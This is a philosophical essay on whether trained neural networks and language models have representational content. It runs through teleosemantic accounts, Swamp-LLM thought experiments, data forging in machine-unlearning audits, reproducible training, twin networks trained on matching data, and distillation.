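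In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske asked why a state comes to control behaviour. In his example, a jay eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and vomits. From then on it avoids monarchs, and also viceroys, which look like monarchs but taste fine. The jay already had some internal state that occurred when it saw a butterfly with those markings. The bad meal connected this state to a new response because of what the state indicated. Dretske held that the state thereby acquired the function of indicating monarchs, so it misrepresents when a viceroy sets it off. He distinguished the triggering cause of the jay's behaviour, the sight of the butterfly, from the structuring cause, whatever connected the state to the response. In a language model, the prompt triggers an answer, and training explains why that prompt leads to that answer.

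If lightning made a duplicate of the jay just after its bad meal, the duplicate would avoid monarchs too. But it would have no history in which its internal state came to cause avoidance because of what that state indicated. On Dretske's account, the state would have no content until the duplicate had learned something for itself.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) allows more ways for this to happen. Shea thinks we attribute content to explain why a system succeeds or fails at a task, so he has to say what counts as a task. An outcome counts if the system produces it robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in varied circumstances, and does so for the right kind of reason. Natural selection may have favoured the outcome, it may have helped this individual survive, the individual may have learned to produce it from feedback, or somebody may have designed the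 system to produce it. For example, a baby reaching for a rattle tends to repeat the movements that got it the rattle. This feedback stabilises the baby's way of reaching, and we can explain its success by internal states that represent where the rattle is.

On this view, Swampman has no content when it first appears, because nothing it has done has yet affected what it goes on to do. This soon changes, because it drinks from a pool, which keeps it alive, and its brain retains whatever worked. Brendan Lalor had already tried in 1998 to make the delay very short, which would bring a historical theory close to the common intuition that Swampman thinks. But the delay needn't be short for every state. A single drink might give content to the state that guided Swampman to the water, but it gives none to the state that corresponds to Davidson's thought of molybdenum, which has played no part in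 anything Swampman has done.

### Whether gradient descent selects anything

Training a network isn't obviously the right kind of process. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary and reproduce, whereas gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a single network without choosing it over rivals.

A small example shows what the adjustment does. Suppose a network has to output 1 if a photograph contains a bird and −1 if it doesn't. It has two inputs, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. The first input is always 1 for a bird and −1 otherwise. The second is 1 or −1 at random. If we call the weights w₁ and w₂, the average squared error over many photographs is:

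loss = (1 − w₁)² + w₂²

If both weights start at 0.5, the slope of the loss is −1 for the first and 1 for the second. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.4, then 0.68 and 0.32, and they keep moving towards 1 and 0. The first weight grows because its input indicates whether there is a bird, and the second shrinks because its input indicates nothing. Much the same happens in Dretske's jay, where a state gains control of an output because of what it indicates.

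Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is a form of artificial selection. Configurations of weights that reduce the error tend to persist, as traits that increase fitness do, and a configuration's function is its role in reducing the error. Mutations are random and the steps of gradient descent are not, but they think this doesn't matter, because both processes supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They seem right about randomness, since breeders can choose which animals to mate, and could even choose which mutations to introduce, without depriving the resulting traits of functions. But their argument doesn't address the fact that training lacks a population.

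Justine Kingsbury's *Learning and Selection* (2008) makes the case that much learning is not selection at all. She worked from a definition by David Hull and colleagues, on which selection consists of repeated cycles of copying and variation, in which the way variants interact with their environment causes some to leave more copies than others. Some learning fits this definition, but she argued that a great deal doesn't, and that teleosemanticists therefore cannot rely on selection during learning to give beliefs their functions. Gradient descent seems to be on the wrong side of her line. In the example, the network never tried out a weight of 0.4 for the first input and found that it did worse than 0.6. The algorithm calculated which way to go from the errors that the existing weight produced. (Engineers often do train several networks and keep the best, which is selection in Hull's sense,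 but it selects whole networks and would leave most of what is inside them unexplained.)

A teleosemanticist can reply that a thing has a historical function if it has been retained because of something it did, and that selection among rivals is only one way this can happen. In the example, the first weight stays near 1 because of what it does. If it drifted down to 0.9, the error would rise and the next step would push it back up.

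Stated this simply, the reply assigns functions to too many things. Mark Bedau described a stick that floats down a stream and gets stuck against a rock, held there by the backwash it creates. The stick stays there because of an effect it has, but nobody thinks that creating backwash is its function. Shea's first condition excludes the stick because the stick doesn't produce its effect in response to varied inputs, whereas a network produces right answers for many different photographs. With that condition added, the reply seems good. Gradient descent may not be selection, but it does what selection was meant to do in teleosemantics, which is to explain why a part is there by what the part did.

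This doesn't give a function to everything inside a trained network. Some weights don't affect the error on any training example and may stay close to their random starting values. A unit that depends on such weights might happen to correlate with something in the world, but that correlation would not be why the unit is there.

### From predicting text to tracking the world

If training gives a model's states functions, we still have to ask what those functions are. Engineers first train a language model to predict the next word or piece of a word in a large collection of texts. The model succeeds if it assigns a high probability to the one that comes next, whether or not the sentence is true. So perhaps its states have only the function of tracking patterns in text.

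Coelho Mollo and Millière take up this worry in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; revised and published in a journal in 2026). The title adapts Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem". Harnad illustrated it with someone who tries to learn Chinese using just a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each word leads only to more words. A language model works on vectors, which are lists of numbers, but seems just as cut off from what the words are about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar point in 2020 by imagining a brilliant octopus that taps an undersea cable, learns the patterns in two castaways' messages and starts sending replies, though it has never encountered the things they mention, such as coconuts.

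Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model's states can be about coconuts if they carry information about coconuts and have a history of selection that gives them the function of carrying it. The first condition is fairly easy to meet. People who wrote about coconuts had mostly dealt with them, or had learned from others who had, so their texts carry traces of what coconuts are like. This connection to coconuts is indirect, but most people's thoughts about enriched uranium are also connected to it indirectly.

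For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict text, from ultimate functions that it fulfils by predicting text. They think the clearest source of ultimate functions is preference tuning, a later stage of training. People compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, and an algorithm changes the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. If the judges consider only accuracy, training will favour internal states that help the model give accurate answers, and they conclude that these states acquire the function of tracking the relevant facts. A model can have such states even if it is often wrong, just as a frog's signal can mean "insect" even if the frog often snaps at dirt.

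However, judges can only prefer the answer they believe is more accurate. If they all think Sydney is the capital of Australia, tuning will favour "Sydney". The frog is in a better position because it gets food only if there really is an insect, whatever anyone thinks. The judge's verdict changes the model's weights, and truth matters only as far as it influences that verdict. A teleosemanticist who fixes content by what brings about success might therefore conclude that the tuned states represent what judges will accept. One could reply that judges are usually right, and that this explains most of what they reward. The worry is also smaller when engineers can reward the outcome itself, as when they run a program the model has written to see if it works. In a 2026 blog post with the same title as the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model's contents may fail to line up with human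 concepts, because its training and its conditions of success are so unlike ours.

Jumbly Grindrod raised a different objection in 2024. He found it odd that tuning, a relatively small addition to a model that can already do impressive things, should determine whether the model has content. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that content doesn't depend on how impressive a system is. Many simple animals have states with content, and a complicated system could produce impressive outputs without having any. Tuning could give content to a state that existed before tuning began, much as an existing biological trait can acquire a new function. Feathers probably existed before any animal flew, and acquired a function in flight when selection started to maintain them for it.

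Their second argument is more tentative and concerns the initial training on text. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a network that memorised every description would use its weights inefficiently. A network can predict more text with the same weights if some of its states track the situations the text describes. Training tends to favour such states because they reduce prediction error.

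The best evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules or mention of a board. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe the results, small classifiers given only the model's internal activity identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the experimenters altered that activity to correspond to a different position, the model's predictions changed to match. The model did equally well when the training data left out all games beginning with one of the four possible opening moves, so it hadn't simply memorised games.

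The intervention shows that the model uses the states the classifiers found. According to the reply about retention, the states exist because tracking the position helped to predict moves, so they have the function of tracking it. But the position needn't have been on a physical board. Li and colleagues generated many of the games by having a computer choose legal moves at random, and those games had no discs, only rules and moves. If the model's states are about anything beyond text, they are about the state of play in a game, which the rules and moves completely determine. Texts about coconuts or elections don't completely determine the facts about them, and Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict their conclusion to limited domains.

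Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something similar outside games. They could read the rough locations of cities and landmarks from the internal activity of Llama 2, a family of models trained only on text, so the activity contains a sort of map. Iwan Williams argued in 2025 that a match between a model's internal structure and the world is not enough for representation. A structure can match many things at once, and a match that the model never uses doesn't help explain what the model does. The match has to explain how the model succeeds at a task, and the model's training history determines what counts as success. If training rewarded only predicting text, the map helped the model predict text about cities, and we need a further argument that success involved the cities themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière try to provide one with their two arguments.

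They also conclude, surprisingly, that training on pictures doesn't necessarily help. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and its training rewards only correct matches. They therefore doubt that its states acquire the function of tracking the things in the pictures, even though it was trained on millions of images. They think a text-only model tuned for accuracy is more likely to have states with the function of tracking things in the world.

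Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects to this whole approach. Cojocariu argues that grounding, if it is real, isn't a relation within language, and that every attempt to specify it only produces another description. This is true of any theory, though, and a description of digestion can be correct even though it isn't itself digestion.

### Words that inherit their reference

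All these arguments concern a model's internal states. Another approach starts with the words it produces. According to Saul Kripke, a name refers to someone because of a chain of communication that leads back to the person who first received it. Someone who has overheard the name "Feynman" and knows only that he was a physicist can still use it to refer to Feynman. Steffen Koch has argued on this basis that language models can very likely refer too. They acquired the name from people who used it of Feynman, and they continue the chain. (If so, one model could presumably pass the name on to another.)

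Kripke required a new speaker to intend to use a name for the same person as the speaker they got it from, and it is disputed whether models have intentions. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that meaning in general depends on intentions. Most expressions could mean several things, and the speaker's intention determines which one is meant. If someone says she is going to the bank, for example, she could be talking about money or a river. The paper concludes that models' words have no meaning because models lack the necessary intentions.

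Grindrod rejects this reasoning. He argues that we should judge a model's words by theories of linguistic meaning, and that they can have meaning even if the model fails the tests for thought. Language differs from thought because a speaker can rely on an existing system of words. He uses Gareth Evans's account of names, which distinguishes people who know a name's bearer and keep up the practice of using the name from those who merely join in, as a model could. He also uses Millikan's account of language, on which words have functions because speakers keep reproducing them for what they do between speakers and hearers. The word "Paris" in a model's answer comes from earlier uses and plausibly has the same function.

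Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever recommended a more general method in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). Philosophers designed their theories of content around human beings, so they mention human features that an AI system may lack. Cappelen and Dever propose to restate each theory more abstractly, by asking what job such a feature does and whether something else could do it. In teleosemantics, for example, a device is there because natural selection favored what it does, and training might do the same job. Similarly, something other than a conscious intention might keep a name attached to its bearer. A restatement has to preserve the distinction between getting something right and getting it wrong, because a theory that is abstract enough will apply to almost anything, including Bedau's stick.

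It is easier to establish that a model's words inherit their reference than that its states have content, but inherited reference proves less. A parrot that has picked up "Paris is the capital of France" might utter a meaningful and true sentence without being in any state with that content. If knowing something requires such a state, the reference of a model's words isn't enough to show that it knows anything. History also matters just as much on this approach, because a duplicate that arose by accident would print "Paris" without having got the word from anybody, so its first answers would not continue any chain.

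### A duplicate with frozen weights

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a "Swamp LLM", an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to be exactly those of a fully trained model. They hold that this duplicate's states have no content, because without a history of selection or learning nothing makes some of its answers correct and others incorrect. But they add, citing Shea, that even brief training would begin to give its states functions.

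This delay is much like Swampman's, except that Swampman's brain changes whenever it does anything, so nobody has to arrange its training. A company that puts a language model into service usually freezes the weights, so conversations don't change the network. Suppose a company does this with the duplicate, and for ten years it answers people's questions just as the trained model would. Because its weights never change, the duplicate can't acquire content through training.

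Connecting the duplicate to a robot would not help either. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks down requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot can carry out. They argue that the robot's interactions with apples give the model's states no new functions, because the robot's success or failure does not change the model's weights.

On Shea's account, an outcome can also acquire the right status by helping a system to persist. The company keeps the duplicate running because its answers are useful, and would delete it if they weren't. So after a while, the duplicate is there because of what it does, though none of its weights has changed. If this counts, its states acquire content unevenly. Once enough people have asked about France, the state that leads it to answer "Paris" has helped to keep it in service. If nobody has ever asked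 for the capital of Mongolia, the state that would lead it to answer has contributed nothing, so that state would have no content yet, even though the answer would be right. This odd result seems to follow from tying functions to actual effects.

One might avoid the oddity by saying that the company's purposes give the duplicate its functions from the first day. The company uses it to answer questions, so an answer is correct if it serves that use. This makes history almost irrelevant, but the duplicate's content then depends on what people want from it. Harnad's problem was to explain how a system's states could have meaning that doesn't depend on somebody else's interpretation, and this reply would give up on solving that problem.

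Changes within a single conversation may offer a faster route. A language model computes each new word from all the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, which includes the conversation so far. Its internal activity therefore changes as the conversation goes on, even though its weights are frozen. Models can learn tasks this way. In an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, GPT-3 saw a few colour words paired with the numerical codes that computers use for those colours, then gave roughly the right codes for other colours. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues found that some networks carry out something like gradient descent within their own activity as they read a series of examples. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite this research and suggest that the process can select patterns of activity that suit a task, including one that involves the world, without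 changing the weights.

If they are right, the same should go for the duplicate. Suppose a user gives it readings from a river gauge one at a time. After each reading, the user asks whether the road flooded that day, then tells it whether its guess was right. After twenty readings it guesses well. A state that registers high water now makes it answer "flooded" because high water and floods went together in the earlier rounds. This looks like what happened to the jay. It also seems to meet Shea's condition, since feedback about success has changed what the duplicate does.

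The duplicate can still count as having changed, even though its weights already determined how it would respond to every possible conversation. A brain's structure at one moment also largely determines how it will respond to later experience, and we still say that people learn. A better objection is that in cases like the colour experiment, the model reads correct answers in the user's examples before it has attempted any of its own. No attempt has succeeded or failed, so nothing has been retained because it worked. This affects Shea's account more than Dretske's, for which it may be enough that a state comes to control the output because of what it indicates. The flood case avoids the objection because the user responds to the duplicate's own guesses.

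Any content the duplicate acquires in this way is limited to what the conversation has taught it, and lasts only while the conversation remains in its context window. Twenty rounds about a river give no content to the state that makes it answer "Paris". If the company lets the duplicate save notes to a file and read them in later conversations, the lesson about the river can last for years, but the file is then part of what has the relevant history. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content in systems like this belongs to the network, to its temporary state or to the larger arrangement of network, memory and tools. For the duplicate, it seems most natural to say that the larger arrangement has learned about the river but the frozen network inside it has learned nothing.

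## The same weights reached from different data

Swampman and the Swamp LLM have no past. Two trained networks could also reach the same weights from different data. This is easiest to see in a network with a single weight.

### Two examples and one update

Suppose a network predicts y by multiplying x by a weight w, and the loss is half the squared error. The slope of the loss, which engineers call the gradient, is then:

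gradient = (w × x − y) × x

The weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. One run trains on the example x = 1, y = 2. The gradient is (0 − 2) × 1 = −2, so the weight moves to 0.2. Another run trains on x = 2, y = 1. The gradient is (0 − 1) × 2 = −2, so the weight also moves to 0.2. Any other example whose x and y multiply to 2, such as x = 4, y = 0.5, would produce the same weight, so nobody could tell from the weight which example was used.

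If each run repeats its example, the weights differ after the next step. The gradients are now −1.8 and −1.2, so the weights become 0.38 and 0.32. In the long run, the first weight approaches 2 and the second approaches 0.5. Keeping the weights equal requires changing the data in one run. At a weight of 0.2, the example x = 2, y = 1.3 also has a gradient of −1.8, so if the second run uses it next, both weights reach 0.38. The matching example for the step after that is x = 2, y = 1.57. Continuing this way, one could construct a second history with different data and, apart from rounding, the same weight at every step.

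Most networks also add constants, which makes matching harder. If the network predicts w × x + b, the gradient for b is the error, so a second example must produce the same error as the first. To match the gradient for w as well, it must have the same x, and therefore the same y. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) points out that only the original example matches both gradients.

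But engineers usually average the gradients over a batch of examples before each step, and batches are easier to match. If w and b are both 0, a batch of (1, 2) and (3, 2) has an average gradient of −4 for w and −2 for b. So does a batch of (2, 1) and (2, 3), which shares no examples with the first.

### Unlearning without changing anything

Computer scientists have studied such matches because of a legal problem. European law gives people a right to have their personal data deleted, but a model trained on the data may still be influenced by it. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove that influence. The most reliable method is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, which takes a lot of computation. Faster methods adjust the existing weights, and their designers have often counted the result as a success if the new weights are close to some that retraining could have produced.

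Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, objected that a model may meet this condition before anyone has done anything to it. Suppose a company logged the weights at each step of its training run and the batch that came next. It could replace every batch containing a certain person's data with one without that data that has almost the same gradient. The edited log would seem to show that the company had trained the same model without the person's data. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

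They tried it on LeNet5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They took training steps whose batches had included a chosen image and searched for substitute batches without it. For each step, they assembled batches at random from the other images, calculated where each would move the weights, and kept the one that came closest to the weights in the log. With 1,000 images in a batch, the resulting weights were about 0.000001 away from the logged ones. The distance was still less than 0.0001 when they used only 1,000 of the dataset's 60,000 images to make the substitutes.

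Large batches help because the update is an average. Two large batches from the same source have nearly the same average gradient, just as two large opinion polls of the same population give nearly the same result. Thudi and colleagues proved that, for any tolerance above zero, the probability that one dataset can replace another from the same source approaches 1 as batches grow. They concluded that neither the final weights nor the whole sequence of weights can show that a model has unlearned something, and that a definition of unlearning has to refer to the procedure.

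There is still a fact about which images the network learned from. The company did use the image, and a log that omits it is false. A historical account of content is consistent with everything Thudi and colleagues found, because it doesn't require that anyone be able to infer a network's past from its weights.

The substitution also makes little difference to content on most historical accounts. A network trained on the substitute batches would still have learned from handwritten digits, and its states would have acquired much the same functions. But the substitution can matter when the data are about particular people. Suppose the deleted record was the only one that mentioned a certain patient. A network trained on substitutes would have had no contact with her, even indirectly. On an account that requires such contact, it could have no states about her, even if its weights were the same.

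### Nearly the same and exactly the same

Thudi and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite show that a different history would have produced the same model. It applies each substitute batch to the weights in the original log, so an error at one step doesn't affect the next. In an actual run on the substitute data, the errors would carry over. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues found that small errors grow during training and produce clearly different final models. They also worked out conditions under which no exact substitute exists at a given step. Every step they sampled met these conditions, although Thudi and colleagues' method would have classed those steps as replaceable.

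Further training can also shrink errors. In the network with one weight, if two runs have reached 0.38 and 0.32 and both then train on x = 1, y = 2, the gap between them shrinks by a tenth at each step. Dixit and colleagues proved a similar result for losses shaped like a single bowl, under certain conditions on the substitutes and the step size. They also constructed a loss with two valleys and started a weight at 0.0001, near the ridge between them. After twenty steps the weight was heading for −2. When they changed only the first data point, from −0.5 to 0.2, it went to 2 instead. The losses of large networks have many valleys, so a near match early in training doesn't guarantee a near match at the end.

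The amount of error an auditor should tolerate depends partly on the hardware. Baluta and colleagues argued that an auditor who reruns a step should accept no error, because the computation is deterministic. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested how closely honest reruns match. They reproduced each step of a LeNet run exactly on the same type of graphics processor, using settings that force it to add numbers in a fixed order. On a different type, the error was about 0.000001, so an auditor without the original hardware has to allow for some error.

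Existing forgeries usually produce errors much larger than this noise. When Suliman and colleagues replaced every example in a batch, at the usual numerical precision, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the largest they had seen in honest reruns. When they replaced just one example in a large batch, the error was sometimes close to the noise, especially if the network already handled the example well, since such an example has a small gradient and hardly affects the batch's average gradient. But a forger has to replace the example every time it occurs, including early in training, when its gradient is often large.

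Suliman and colleagues also looked for exact matches outside the original dataset, which Baluta and colleagues' proof had not covered. They showed that in a standard classifier two different single examples never have the same gradient, but two different batches can if they contain enough adjustable values. A batch of 32 digit images with 784 pixels each contains 25,088 pixel values. In a network whose first layer has eight units, 8 × (784 + 32) = 6,528 conditions are enough to keep the gradient unchanged, which leaves infinitely many ways to alter the pixels. They constructed such a batch, with an error of about 0.0000001. However, the altered pixels may have values that no real image file could contain, and Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a valid substitute is computationally infeasible.

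Dixit and colleagues use geometry to reach a similar conclusion. In the simple networks they analysed first, the examples that exactly match a given one take up no volume in the space of possible examples, just as a line takes up no volume in a room. A forger can calculate such examples but would almost never find one by sampling real data. The forged data should therefore look odd, and an auditor could test for that.

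Exact matches are rare, which matters a great deal to an auditor, but a thought experiment needs only one, and the Swampman case is also unlikely. Rounding also makes exact matches easier to reach than they appear. If a computer stored weights to one decimal place, updates that led to 0.38 and 0.36 would both leave the weight at 0.4. Real computers round much more finely, but two histories still need only bring each weight close enough to be stored as the same number.

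More recent work has mostly accepted that the weights alone can't show which data a model learned from. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proves that a method that claims to unlearn without reference to how the model was trained can do no better than retraining from scratch if its guarantee holds for every learning algorithm. According to *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026), there is still no check on unlearning that is both accurate and widely applicable, and most checks rely on a model's outputs. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) propose keeping a signed record during training that commits the trainer to the data used at each step. A verifier then checks a random sample of steps by running them again. They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, and for the largest it added at most 19 per cent to the running time.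 If the record is sound, it shows which data the model learned from.

### Repeating a run exactly

Conversely, the same data can lead to different weights. If the starting weights, the order of the data and every other setting are the same, training should in principle produce the same weights each time. But computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and stores 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and stores 1,010. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of small units, and different models of processor split them differently.

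*OPEN-1B* (2026) therefore distinguishes determinism, getting the same result each time on the same machine, from reproducibility, getting the same bits on different hardware. Determinism is now fairly routine for small networks. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) trained each of its networks for classifying medical images twice on the same hardware, and short codes calculated from all the weights matched. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training of its large model V4 deterministic from end to end. Reproducibility is harder, but *OPEN-1B* provides tools for auditing any step of its model's initial training on several kinds of processor, and *CertiSum* (2026) describes a method that keeps training bit-for-bit identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips.

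### One table in two worlds

If training is exactly reproducible, two models can get identical weights without anyone searching for matching batches. Suppose that in one world a surveyor records the floor areas of flats, in tens of square metres, and their monthly rents, in hundreds of pounds. In another, a forester records the girths of trees, in tenths of a metre, and their heights, in metres. By coincidence, both write down the same pairs of numbers in the same order: 4 and 12, 5 and 15, 6 and 18, and so on.

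An engineer in each world removes the headings and trains a network to predict the second number from the first. Each network multiplies its input by a single weight, which starts at 0, and both engineers use a step size of 0.01. The first pair moves each weight to 0.48, and the second moves it to 1.11. After many more pairs, both weights are very close to 3, and they are identical to the last bit because the two computers did the same arithmetic. The training histories differ only in what people measured to get the numbers.

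The same can happen with a network of any size, and with text instead of numbers, as in a version of Putnam's Twin Earth. Suppose that people on Earth and Twin Earth, who know no chemistry, have written exactly the same books about rivers, rain and thirst. A language model trained on Earth's books would have the same weights as one trained on Twin Earth's, though Earth's books are about H2O and Twin Earth's are about XYZ.

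On most historical accounts, the surveyor's network represents rents and the forester's represents heights. Dretske could say that a state came to control the output in the first network because it indicated a flat's rent, and in the second because it indicated a tree's height. The worry about judges who reward whatever they believe is accurate applies here too, since training would have favoured 15 if the surveyor had written 15 for a flat that cost £1,400. The reply to that worry also applies, because the surveyor's numbers are mostly correct.

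If each network receives the number 7, both answer 21. In the first world, the 7 comes from a flat of 70 square metres that rents for £2,100, so the answer is right. In the second, it comes from a tree 70 centimetres round and 19 metres tall, so the answer is two metres too high. Only the second network has made a mistake, even though both have the same weights and are in the same state.

Defenders of history-free accounts can agree with all of this, because the two networks are used in different settings. People in one world apply the network to flats and use its answers to set rents, while people in the other apply it to trees. As long as each network remains in its own world, an account based on its present use gives it the same content as an account based on its history.

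### Both networks in a letting agency

To separate the accounts, suppose someone takes the forester's network to the surveyor's world and installs it alongside the surveyor's network in a letting agency. Each network now receives the floor areas of flats, and a pricing program advertises each flat at the rent the network's output indicates. For the flat of 70 square metres, both networks output 21, and the program advertises it at £2,100.

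On a history-free account, both networks now represent rents. Their estimates are correct for this flat and will be wrong for a similar one if it rents for only £1,900. An account modelled on success semantics gives this result because advertising a flat at £2,100 achieves what the agency wants only if the flat will rent for £2,100.

On a historical account that looks to training, the forester's network still represents the height of a tree, at least at first. Its answer about the flat is therefore either false, since there is no tree 21 metres tall, or not about anything, and in neither case is it a true statement about rent. When the flat is worth only £1,900, the answer is not a mistake about rent either, although the agency loses just as much by relying on it.

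This case resembles that of the traveller who has just arrived on Twin Earth and still means H2O by "water". But the traveller's memories and plans to go home give his past some influence on the present, and the forester's network has nothing similar. Anything that reads its states, including a reporter (a component trained to answer questions from those states), receives the same numbers as it would from the surveyor's network. We can predict when the agency will gain or lose money by describing both networks as representing rents, and describing one of them as representing trees doesn't help us predict anything more about what happens in the agency.

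The surveyor's network seems to deserve more trust because of its history. It gives good answers about flats because it was trained on flats, whereas the forester's does so only because two tables happened to match. A cautious agent who knew this would use the surveyor's. But this difference concerns the agent's reasons for relying on an answer, and so bears on warrant. The two networks' answers could still mean the same thing.

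Historical accounts also give conflicting answers in the agency case. The consumer in Papineau's formula would be the pricing program, which somebody designed to set rents. Taken literally, the formula implies that the forester's network represents rents as soon as it is connected to the program. An account like Neander's, which bases content on the producer, would still suggest that the network represents trees. Papineau could reply that his formula is meant for producers and consumers that were shaped to work together, but then he would have to say what a state represents when they weren't.

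A network's history includes its engineer's intentions as well as its training data, and the two can conflict. Suppose both tables exist in one world, and an engineer who wants to predict rents downloads the forester's table by mistake. Her network represents rents if a device gets its function from what its maker wanted, as a can opener does, but trees if it gets its function from what it learned from. Content depends on history on both views, so that claim alone doesn't determine what her network represents.

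History-free accounts work less well when nobody is using the networks. Suppose both files are on a disk in the same office and nothing is connected to either. On a historical account, one can still be about rents and the other about trees. On a history-free account, they must have the same content, if any, and it is hard to say what that would be. Multiplying by three fits the rents and the trees equally well, and it also gives the perimeter of an equilateral triangle from the length of a side.

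If the unused networks represent only that one number is three times another, they would stay correct whatever happened to rents or trees, and would be wrong only if the weight were slightly off or the computer malfunctioned. What each network would represent if somebody used it depends on who that is and what they connect it to, which again raises Millikan's question about which possible situations count. A defender of a history-free account might do better to accept that an unused network with a single weight represents nothing. It is less plausible that an unused large language model represents nothing, because its states have so many relations to one another that few subjects besides the actual one would fit them all, although H2O and XYZ would still fit equally well.

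## A student model trained on another model's outputs

Many networks get their abilities from another network through distillation, which means training one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use distillation to make small, cheap models that behave much like large ones. A good student gives mostly the same answers as its teacher, but it has a different training history and may not have been trained on any of the data used to train the teacher.

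### How distillation works

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form. Suppose the teacher recognises handwritten digits. For each image, it computes a score for each digit and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of digit i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all digits j

Here zᵢ is the score for digit i, and T, called the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose that, ignoring the other digits, an image of a 2 gets a score of 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 0 for "7". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 99.7, 0.25 and 0.005 per cent. At a temperature of 5, they are about 70, 21 and 9 per cent. Both sets of probabilities contain the information that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, but that information influences a student's training much more at the higher temperature.

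The engineer runs the teacher on a collection of images, called the transfer set, and records its probabilities. The student then trains on the same images with this loss:

loss = − sum of pᵢ × log qᵢ over all digits i

The teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q, both at the raised temperature. The loss is smallest when p and q are equal. The student never receives the teacher's weights or internal activity, and it doesn't need the correct labels or the images the teacher trained on.

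Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student then got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong, mostly because a constant that governs how readily it answers "3" was too low. After they raised the constant to the value that gave the best test results, the student got 98.6 per cent of the threes right. Its only information about threes during training came from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

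Hinton and colleagues suggested thinking of a model's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs rather than its particular weights. If so, a student that gives the same output as its teacher for every input knows everything the teacher knows. This view goes further than most history-free accounts, because it excludes internal structure as well as training history.

### Copies and students

An engineer can pass on a teacher model's abilities by copying its weights file. She can also distil the teacher into a student with the same initial weights, or into one with different initial weights and perhaps a different architecture.

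Copying is the simplest case for Millikan, since people usually copy a file because the original works, and the copy's parts then inherit the original's functions. (A copy that somebody makes just to test a new disk is less clear, though there might have been no file to copy if the original had never worked.)

Distillation mainly copies behaviour. In her 1984 book, Millikan held that one thing is a copy of another only if it would have been correspondingly different had the original been different. A student's outputs meet this condition, at least roughly, but its internal states generally don't. If the teacher had produced the same outputs by quite different internal means, a student with its own random starting weights would have turned out exactly the same. So a student's answers may belong to a lineage that runs back through the teacher, much as a model's word "Paris" belongs to one that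 runs back through human texts. But the states that produce those answers are not copies of the teacher's states, and their functions, if they have any, must come from somewhere else.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows how different those states can be. The teacher came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each picture by taking a pixel's position and giving its colour, and the teacher draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a layered version of the teacher, replaced its weights with random ones, and used gradient descent to train the new network to give the same colour at every pixel. The two skulls look identical, and since the picture covers every input, the networks' behaviour matches about as closely as it can.

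Each unit's activity across all the positions also forms a picture, so the researchers could see each step of the drawing. In the original network, the left and right sides match from the early layers onwards, and particular units correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the student, the internal pictures are disorderly and become symmetrical only at the output. The researchers also varied the weights one at a time. In the original, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, whereas in the student every weight they varied distorted the skull in a meaningless way. They analysed only three pictures in depth, and breeding is very unlike ordinary training, so most students probably differ less from their teachers than this one does. Still, the skull shows that a student can reproduce all of a teacher's behaviour without reproducing its internal states.

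### A teacher that takes rooks for crows

A student model's states could still get functions from the student's own training. That training rewarded the student for matching the teacher, so its states may represent the teacher's outputs. Or they may represent the world by way of the teacher, as a newspaper reader's beliefs about a distant war are about the war, not the newspaper.

These readings give different results when the teacher makes a systematic error. Suppose a teacher identifies birds from photographs and is always right, except that it calls every rook a crow. An engineer trains a student on the teacher's answers to unlabelled photographs, and the student also answers "crow" when shown a rook. The student's state is true if it is about the teacher's output, because the teacher would answer "crow", and false if it is about the bird. Now suppose the student answers "rook" for one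 photograph of a rook. This is a mistake on the first reading and correct on the second.

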